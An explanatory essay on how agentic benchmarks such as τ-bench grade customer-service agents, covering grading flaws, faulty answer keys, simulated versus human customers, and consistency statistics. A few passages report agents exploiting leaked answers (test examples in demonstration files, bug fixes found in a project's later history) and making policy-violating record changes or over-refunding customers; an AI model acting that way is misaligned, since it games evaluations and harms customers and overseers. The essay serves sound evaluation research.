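The database check can also pass agents that cannot do the job. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the GPT-4o agent did. In the tasks it passed, the passenger asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse, but an agent that does nothing also passes because both leave the database unchanged.

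The average score is hard to interpret because an agent can pass 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) by leaving the records alone. Suppose one agent does so in all 19 and completes 11 of the other 31. Another completes 30 of the 31 but fails all 19 by granting the forbidden requests. Both score 60%, even though the first fails most passengers with a valid request. An auditor can expose the problem by running a do-nothing agent as a baseline, and can report the refusal tasks separately so that readers can tell these agents apart.

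Zhu and colleagues turned findings like this into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its criteria include task validity (an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested) and outcome validity (a positive grade indicates success). If a test is graded by final state, for instance, the answer key should include every state that a correct solution can produce. Designers should also keep the answers out of the agent's reach and, ideally, supply a program that solves each task, to prove it is solvable.

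When the researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. They report relative errors of up to 100%, which means the error can be as large as the score itself. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, an agent could score 100% without resolving any tasks. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input.

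Agents also pass when the answers leak. In December 2025, Princeton's team removed all results for one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard after finding test examples in the file of demonstrations that the agent used. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites coding agents that found the fix for a bug in the project's later history.

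Grading can also fail because of how the software counts failed runs. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times and then left them out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks even though half of its runs there ended in an empty response. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, its score was 28.7%. The same correction made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so the error inflated the scores of weak models most.

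*MAD-OPD* also leaves out runs that fail to execute, but accepts a result only if at least 90% of runs executed. This limits the damage. If a share e of the runs execute and the agent passes a share s of those, it has passed e·s of all runs, and the reported score is too high by

s − e·s = s(1 − e)

When e is at least 0.9, that is at most ten percentage points, which can still be more than the difference between two competing products.

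An agent may also break rules and still reach the right final state. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8–17% of the calls that changed records violated the policy even when the final database was correct. In real use, a passenger may object to a change they did not agree to, even if it matches the answer key.

### Correct work marked wrong

The same grading can fail an agent that acted correctly. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Amazon researchers, checked every airline and retail task by hand. It estimated that faults in the tasks capped scores at roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks, the customer's instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", when the answer key accepted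 only one of them. Other keys accepted only one sequence of steps, or one number of bags, where the policy allowed several.

Some answer keys contradicted the policy. In one airline task, the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy permits such compensation only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither. A single wrong key can therefore fail an agent that follows the policy and pass one that violates it.

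Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench had inherited these faults. The faults capped scores at about 70%, which probably explains why Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly tied before Anthropic's corrections.

It is harder to say whether the grading was wrong in the basic economy runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the cabin upgrade as a "legitimate" solution. The answer depends on what the airline wants its fare rules to achieve, which nobody can learn by inspecting the grading code.

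Researchers at Princeton deleted 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. In some, the answer key was wrong or contradicted the policy. In others, the description was ambiguous or the task required an action on a date already past. The highest leaderboard score is 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*) and 58.8% on all 50 (*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*). Deleting tasks is quick and requires no new wording, but it can change what the test covers. Tasks with many steps offer more opportunities for an ambiguous instruction or a second valid solution, so the remaining 26 may also be easier.

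Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of airline runs and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused scores to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents passed a task on all five attempts. They argue that evaluators need to read logs even when the grading is good, because a pass or fail gives so little information. They cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which the database check counts like any other failure.

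### Automated audits of benchmarks

Checking tasks by hand is slow, and in 2026 researchers began to automate it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It checked each task's instructions, files and grading code for faults. For example, a prompt might say "sort the records" when the test accepts only one order, or it might tell the agent to use a program that isn't installed.

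The auditor found a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but 42% in medicine and 38% in a group of professional benchmarks. Auditors of medical or legal products are likely to use tests from the last two groups, where answers are often harder to specify.

These rates depend on how often the automated auditor was right. People reviewed 56 of its major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partly correct findings count. If 73% of all its major findings were fully correct, about 19% of all tasks would have a major fault. But the auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed fixes to 22 of its tasks. Wang and colleagues identified 21 separate faults behind 18 of these fixes, and the auditor had independently found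 14 of those faults. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be above or below 25.7%.

SWE-bench Verified's tests also have faults, apart from whether maintainers would want the patches. Zhu and colleagues report that the tests miss important cases, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark internally, and its post explaining why included two examples of tasks with unreliable grading. The automated auditor had flagged both tasks without seeing the post.

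Wang and colleagues found that leaving out faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how some models ranked. These gains could be circular, at least when the auditor reads logs of earlier runs. If it tends to mark a task as faulty whenever agents fail, removing the tasks it flags will raise scores even if nothing is wrong with them. The researchers report a test that counts against this explanation. Human reviewers also fully confirmed 23 of the 25 SWE-bench Verified findings they checked, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the scores.

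### What repair restores

Sierra and others reply to such findings by repairing the tasks. Cuadron and colleagues released their corrected version as τ-bench Verified, and Sierra later adopted many of their changes, along with some from Anthropic. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
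| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The three models scored within six points of each other on the original airline tasks, with GPT-5 last. After the tasks were repaired, the scores spread over 20 points and GPT-5 came first. The faulty tasks had hidden how well strong models could perform, and a buyer relying on the original scores would have ranked the three badly. Scores changed much less in retail, where fewer answer keys were wrong.

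One round of repair seldom fixes every task. Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid in 2026. On six airline tasks that they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose from 28% to 78%. They also translated these tasks into Japanese, but that probably made them harder, because the same model's score fell from 95% to 85% on the airline tasks that they only translated. Review before release can prevent some invalid tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test with emotional simulated customers, checked all 580 of its tasks by hand and corrected 101 before publication.

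Repairs have mostly raised scores, perhaps partly because people look for faults in failed runs. Someone who reads a failed run may find that the grader rejected correct work and then correct the key, but nobody has a reason to open the log of a run that passed undeservedly. Amazon and Anthropic, which contributed many of the fixes, also develop models whose scores depend on those fixes. This is not evidence that the fixes are wrong, and Cuadron and colleagues published theirs for others to check. But an auditor who relies on a repaired test should ask whether anyone also examined a sample of the passes. Yano and colleagues did look for undeserved credit, and their change to the scoring sharply lowered the results of weak models.

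Repairing the tasks changes the test, so scores from before and after a repair are not directly comparable. GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose 34 points after the repair, though the model had not changed. Comparing its original score with a newer model's score on the repaired tasks would mistake much of the repair's effect for progress. Rerunning the old model on the repaired tasks avoids this error, if its developer still offers the model. If only the answer key has changed, stored logs may be enough, because a program can compare the old final databases with the new key. If the customer's instructions have changed, new conversations are needed because the customer might say something different.

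A comparison on unrepaired tasks can still be sound if the faults affect both sides equally. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) relies on this assumption when it compares human and simulated customers on the original 165 tasks. The assumption is riskier when comparing models, as GPT-5's move from last place to first shows.

A benchmark's name is no longer enough to identify the tasks a model faced. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists an average for Qwen3.5-397B of 87.9% from Sierra's own leaderboard and 86.7% from the model's developer, who used Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks. The small difference could come from the tasks, the simulated customer or chance. An audit report should therefore state which version of the tasks was used, which model played the customer and how runs that failed to execute were handled.

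## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

An auditor can't test a customer-service agent with a fixed list of messages, because a customer's next message depends on the agent's last reply. Most developers have a second language model play the customer, as in the τ-bench task about Mei Davis. How well the results apply to real customers depends partly on how closely the simulated customer behaves like them.

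A simulated customer writes the customer's side of the conversation and may also rate the service afterwards, as a customer might in a survey. τ-bench uses simulated customers only for the conversation, since a program does the grading. A model could be good at one of these roles and bad at the other.

### People in the customer's place

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested both roles in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's original 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, which produced 495 conversations with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same agent with 31 language models playing the customer and compared the models' behaviour with people's on four dimensions.

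People were much terser than GPT-4o. They wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and used polite words in 15% of turns, compared with 49%. People also gave information more gradually. In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and for the order number if the customer had it. A person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o answered every part of the request in full sentences, saying it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

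The third dimension is clarification, which includes how often customers sound unsure. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people. The fourth is how customers react to the agent's errors. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person bluntly rejected the booking and repeated the objection. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for another trip. The scores for this dimension are the least reliable, because they count words such as "instead" in every turn, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

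To turn these comparisons into scores, Zhou and colleagues take the simulator's average on a measure, M, and the human average, H, and compute

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

A perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its share of short turns scores about 7. The User-Sim Index averages six scores: one for each of the four dimensions, one for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and one for how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, at 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7.

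The behavioural scores compare averages, so a simulator could score well by simulating the same typical customer every time. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by clustering behaviours and comparing how real and simulated users are distributed across the clusters.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It appeared to perform better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Using a more capable model as the customer did not reliably help, since Claude Opus 4 had an index of 59.2 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini had one of 72.1.

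The models were also unreliable as raters. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A company that used such ratings in place of a satisfaction survey would probably think its customers were happier than they really were.

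### Measuring calibration error

A simulator can get the average success rate nearly right by making some tasks too hard and others too easy. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measure this with a calibration error. They sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and compute

ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people in group *i*, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. Take an invented example with three groups:

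| Tasks | Share of conversations | Success with people | Success with simulator | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 30% | 10% | 6 points |
| Medium | 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 8 points |
| Easy | 0.3 | 80% | 90% | 3 points |

The calibration error is 6 + 8 + 3, or 17 points. The overall success rates, 49% with people and 54% with the simulator, differ by only 5 points because the error on hard tasks partly cancels the others. If the simulator had erred in the same direction in every group, the calibration error would have equalled the overall gap.

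Seshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with participants in the United States and 50% with simulated customers, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

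The choice of simulator affected the results too. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

The error also depended on who the real customers were. The researchers recruited white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the white participants and 39.4% with the Black participants, and the calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

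The simulated average of 50% was therefore about right for one group and more than 10 points too high for the other. The study doesn't establish why, and it can't separate race from dialect because the two varied together. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for the Black participants (39% of tasks, compared with 25%).

Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with participants in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and these differences were not statistically significant. The calibration errors were 18.9 points for India, 15.6 for Kenya and 17.6 for Nigeria, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

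A simulator that behaves less like people can also be better calibrated. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index but an error of 11.9 points. An auditor who only wants to estimate the success rate might reasonably prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Do simulators make the hardest tasks too hard?

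Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that they made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | 165-task study (Zhou) | 18-task study (Seshadri) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks people attempted | All retail and airline tasks | Three retail tasks at each of six difficulty levels |
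| Participants | 451, United States | About 40 in most groups; United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 models | GPT-4o |
| Measure of difficulty | Average success across all simulators | Success in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer |

In both studies, simulated customers tended to raise the agent's average success, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The studies disagree about the hardest tasks, where the way Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks probably matters. They put a task in the hardest group if the agent had failed all five simulated runs. The simulated score for that group is therefore zero, and the agent's score with people can only equal or exceed it.

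Some of those tasks may also have ended up there by bad luck. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Running the same tasks again with new simulated customers would show how much of the gap is due to chance. The groups were unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another group when the researchers told the simulator to be less polite.

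The same explanation does not work for the medium tasks, so the evidence that simulators make them too easy is stronger. Their simulated success rate of 60% was already a little below the average for all retail tasks, and a second set of simulated runs would be more likely to raise it than to lower it towards the 39% seen with people.

Newer models appear to inflate success further. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. The calibration errors range from 18.8 to 20.8 points, as do the overall gaps between simulated and real success rates. The formula gives this result when a simulator doesn't underestimate success in any difficulty group.

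However, the human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues reported, and their agent was GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than from easier customers.

### Satisfied customers in failed runs

After each of 495 conversations, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task. τ-bench's database check passed 63.6% of the conversations and failed about 180. Participants said the agent had completed the task in 70.6% of those failed conversations, or about 127.

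The check may have been too strict. The study used the original tasks, whose faults, by Cuadron and colleagues' estimate, capped scores at about 70% for airline and 92% for retail. With three conversations per task, these caps imply about 73 failures that no agent could have avoided:

3 × (50 × 0.30 + 115 × 0.08) ≈ 73

Even if participants had judged all 73 successful, about 54 of the 127 would remain unexplained. The estimate is rough because a person may also read an ambiguous instruction differently from a model.

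Participants may also have been unable to see what had gone wrong, because they worked from the customer's instructions and not the agent's policy. The chat window showed them some of the agent's tool calls, but they would have needed the policy to recognise a forbidden one. A passenger who receives a refund that the policy forbids, for example, has good reason to report success.

The customer may also have made the mistake. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. For example, a customer who forgets one of three requests may still leave satisfied. The check would correctly mark the task incomplete because the database is missing a change, but the agent would have done everything the customer asked. These percentages come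 from a different agent, so they can't be applied directly to the 127 runs.

An expert with the logs and the policy could determine whether each of the 127 runs involved a wrong answer key, a policy breach or a customer's mistake. Until someone does, an auditor should not count the runs as successes just because the customers were satisfied.

Participants also judged a third of the runs that passed the check to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these were probably correct refusals, where the agent did its job but the customer didn't get what they wanted. The survey let participants answer that a policy had prevented the agent from completing the task, and 81% of the conversations they marked this way passed the check.

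### Comparing agents cheaply and repeatedly

The case for simulators is strongest when a developer has many versions of an agent to compare. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked through mathematics problems or wrote documents with the help of nine AI assistants. A conversation with a person cost $5.33 in the tutoring task and $6.50 in the writing task, compared with about 10 cents with the best simulators.

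Simulators also make a test easier to repeat, because a developer can try every version of an agent on the same simulated customers. By contrast, when two real people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time, so a small human test could easily favour the wrong assistant.

Dou and colleagues then used a rank correlation to check whether simulators ranked assistants the same way people did. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulator received a profile of a user's knowledge, preferences or style.

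These figures support using simulators to find clearly better or worse assistants. The figures may overstate how well the method would work with new customers, because the researchers took the profiles from the same human conversations used for the comparison. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to all but two of the nine assistants, so the result is weaker evidence about assistants of similar quality.

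A fair comparison also requires the same simulator for every agent. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, ran one GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks with seven models as the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, so a company could raise its agent's score by about 15 points just by changing the simulated customer.

In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated customers did not follow their own instructions. In one, the simulated customer claimed to be turning off a phone's airplane mode but never used the tool that would have done so. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. The exact rate is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and applied them, and only one person checked a sample of its work.

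Jain and Sandhu found that the agent's success rate barely changed when simulated customers gave information early. This gives little support to Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that early disclosure helps make simulated customers too easy. It may matter more that simulated customers follow instructions more exactly than people do, which would fit Seshadri and colleagues' finding that people caused more of the failures. Early disclosure did change what the test covered, because the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs. An auditor would learn less from those runs about whether an agent asks for the right information.

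### Making simulated customers more realistic

Telling the model to behave more like a person did not make it a better simulated user overall when Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

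Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with smaller changes to the prompt. Telling the simulator to limit its politeness reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from the participants' country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Because the same change can improve a simulator for one group and make it worse for another, a developer needs human data to check its effect.

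Other researchers train models specifically to play users. Models trained as assistants write clear, complete and cooperative messages, which makes them poorly suited to imitating an impatient customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the user's next message. When UserLM-8b replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user in coding and mathematics conversations, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

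A simulated user that lowers an agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with human users, which the researchers attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM-8b had an index of only 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, first on users' messages and then on people's own explanations of why they had written them. Finally, they rewarded it for reproducing 13 awkward habits at suitable moments, such as changing a request halfway through or refusing to clarify it. Its calibration error on τ-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people.

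MIMESIS still doesn't write much like a customer, scoring 52 for communication style compared with 87 for people. On a version of the User-Sim Index without survey answers, it scored 80.2 and people scored 91.8. These figures aren't comparable with the 76.0 and 92.7 for the full index. Osim-8B, a simulator from the project *OdysSim* (2026), scored slightly higher at 80.4 but had twice the calibration error.

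Evidence also suggests that realistic simulators help when developers use them for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a role-playing model did no better than the original, winning 51% of comparisons, while the copy trained against a simulator built from real users' messages won 58%.

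### Checking a sample with people

Zhou and colleagues propose that developers use simulators for broad comparisons and then have people attempt a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions still hold when people attempt the tasks.

Such a check can also correct the estimated success rate. Suppose an airline's agent passes 80% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On a representative 100 of them, it passes 78% with the simulator and 66% with people. The simulator overstates the success rate by 12 points on the sample, so the best estimate for all 1,000 is 80 − 12, or 68%. If the airline includes extra hard tasks in the sample, it should correct separately for each level of difficulty. It also needs people to test each agent it is seriously considering, because the success rate of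 an agent that asks clear questions may drop less than another's when customers are confused. The findings on dialect are a reason to choose testers who resemble the airline's passengers.

Before paying for human testers, the airline can check that the simulator is fit to use. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) requires a simulated customer to make every request it was given and no others, and repeated runs with an unchanged agent to give stable results.

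Human testers are also limited, because they are usually playing a part. Someone paid to return an air purifier has been told to want a refund and has no reason to give up and go elsewhere. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) examined this problem using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a second model rated how close the real and simulated customers seemed to buying.

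The simulator overstated the interest of eventual buyers by 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and that of non-buyers by 0.40. Real non-buyers resisted the sales pitch in 25.1% of the messages examined, while simulated ones did so in 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest hardly narrowed the gap between the errors for the two groups, because it made eventual buyers too reluctant.

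This error may not be the same size in ordinary customer service, since returning an air purifier is different from deciding whether to join a matchmaking service. But customers do make this kind of decision when an agent sells upgrades or tries to talk them out of cancelling. For such an agent, the airline would need to compare the simulator with records of what its own passengers did, since paid testers would have the same difficulty walking away.

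## What repeated runs and limited samples can establish

An agent that rebooks a passenger correctly may fail when the same passenger makes the same request again. Language models generate words partly at random, and a simulated customer writes different messages in each run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned off the models' random word choice where they could, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. A single success shows that an agent can do a task but is weak evidence of its success rate.

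### Success in every attempt

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, together with τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. To estimate it, an auditor runs each task n times, counts the c successes and computes

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs of a task. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and 5 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

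The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as programmers do with automated tests. It is a poor guide to performance in customer service, where a second attempt may come too late for a passenger whose booking the agent has cancelled by mistake.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures:

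| | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always solves the same three quarters of tasks | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent B solves every task three times in four | 75% | 10% (0.75⁸) | almost 100% |

If each passenger asks once, both agents serve 75% of them correctly. But Agent A fails repeatedly on the same requests, so the airline can identify those and send them to its staff. Agent B can fail on any request, so the airline would have to check them all.

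Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues' GPT-4o agent averaged about 61% on the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2%. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make changes in software products, ran each task three times. Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8%, the highest of 11 models. It succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%, so its result varied between runs on about 29% of tasks.

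Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency in another way. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B 0.25. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, one agent had an accuracy of 78.5% and a consistency of 0.50, while another had 59.2% and 0.65. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers corrected an error in this calculation after an early preprint. An agent that fails every task every time would also score 1, and one with only 32.1% accuracy had the second-highest consistency, so a buyer should read consistency and accuracy together.

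The researchers combined measures of consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success into an overall measure of reliability. Across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The study used only one agent design per benchmark, so other designs might do better. The researchers also found that many agents were sensitive to rewording of their instructions, which an auditor would miss by repeating every task word for word.

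### What a run of successes rules out

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A failure rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 failures in 100,000 cases. The agent may fail much less often than that, but 300 successful runs can't show it. For any large number n of runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so an auditor needs about 30,000 such runs to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

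The calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to about 2%. Im's judge caught at most one forbidden change in 11. With a judge that lenient, the bound on such changes after 300 passes would be at least about 11%.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a disaster is very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that target by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such an error. An airline that must never issue a certain kind of refund would do better to build the rule into the refund tool, so that the tool rejects these requests whatever the agent does.

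### Many runs of a few tasks

The 300 runs in this example were independent. If an auditor instead runs 30 tasks ten times each, the results are less informative about other requests, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give equally precise results. For T tasks with m runs each, it is

n_eff = T·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

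The correlation ρ measures how strongly the result depends on the task. It is 1 for Agent A, which gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 0 for Agent B, for which all tasks are equally hard.

An auditor can estimate ρ from repeated runs. Write P₁ for the average success rate and P₂ for pass^2. Then

ρ = (P₂ − P₁²) / (P₁ − P₁²)

Kimi-K3's scores on E-Bench imply that it succeeded in all three runs on 58.8% of tasks, in two runs on 16.1% and in one run on 12.7%. For tasks where it succeeded twice, one of the three possible pairs of runs has two successes, so P₂ is 0.588 + 0.161/3, or 0.642. With P₁ at 0.738, ρ is about 0.5.

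At that value, ten runs of 30 tasks have an effective sample size of

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

If the agent's score is 75%, its margin of error is about 11.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points for 300 separate tasks. Running the 30 tasks a hundred times each would raise the effective sample size only to 59. Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, but an auditor who wants a precise success rate should spend most of the budget on new tasks.

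The problem is worse when there are no failures, because the auditor then can't estimate ρ. If failures depend entirely on the task, 300 clean runs spread across 30 tasks count as only 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Princeton's airline leaderboard uses 26 tasks with five runs each. If ρ is again 0.5, the effective sample size is 43, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 points as an estimate of performance on airline requests in general. The three most accurate agents scored 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%. Differences between their scores are more precise than the scores themselves because all three agents faced the same hard requests, but a buyer should not choose between them on gaps this small.

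### Humanity's First Exam

Related questions can cause the same problem as repeated runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The test has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

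*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports test results for 18 models. The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

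GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, and Faisal gives its single-attempt accuracy as 97.8%. If its errors had been independent across answers, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families, which makes it more like Agent A than Agent B.

The researchers allowed for this clustering when they calculated the uncertainty of the scores. They drew whole families of prompts at random, recalculated the score and repeated this 10,000 times (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Drawing single prompts would have treated 544 related prompts as independent and made the scores look too precise. A simple approximation gives a margin of error of four or five points for a score of 92.4% on 136 families.

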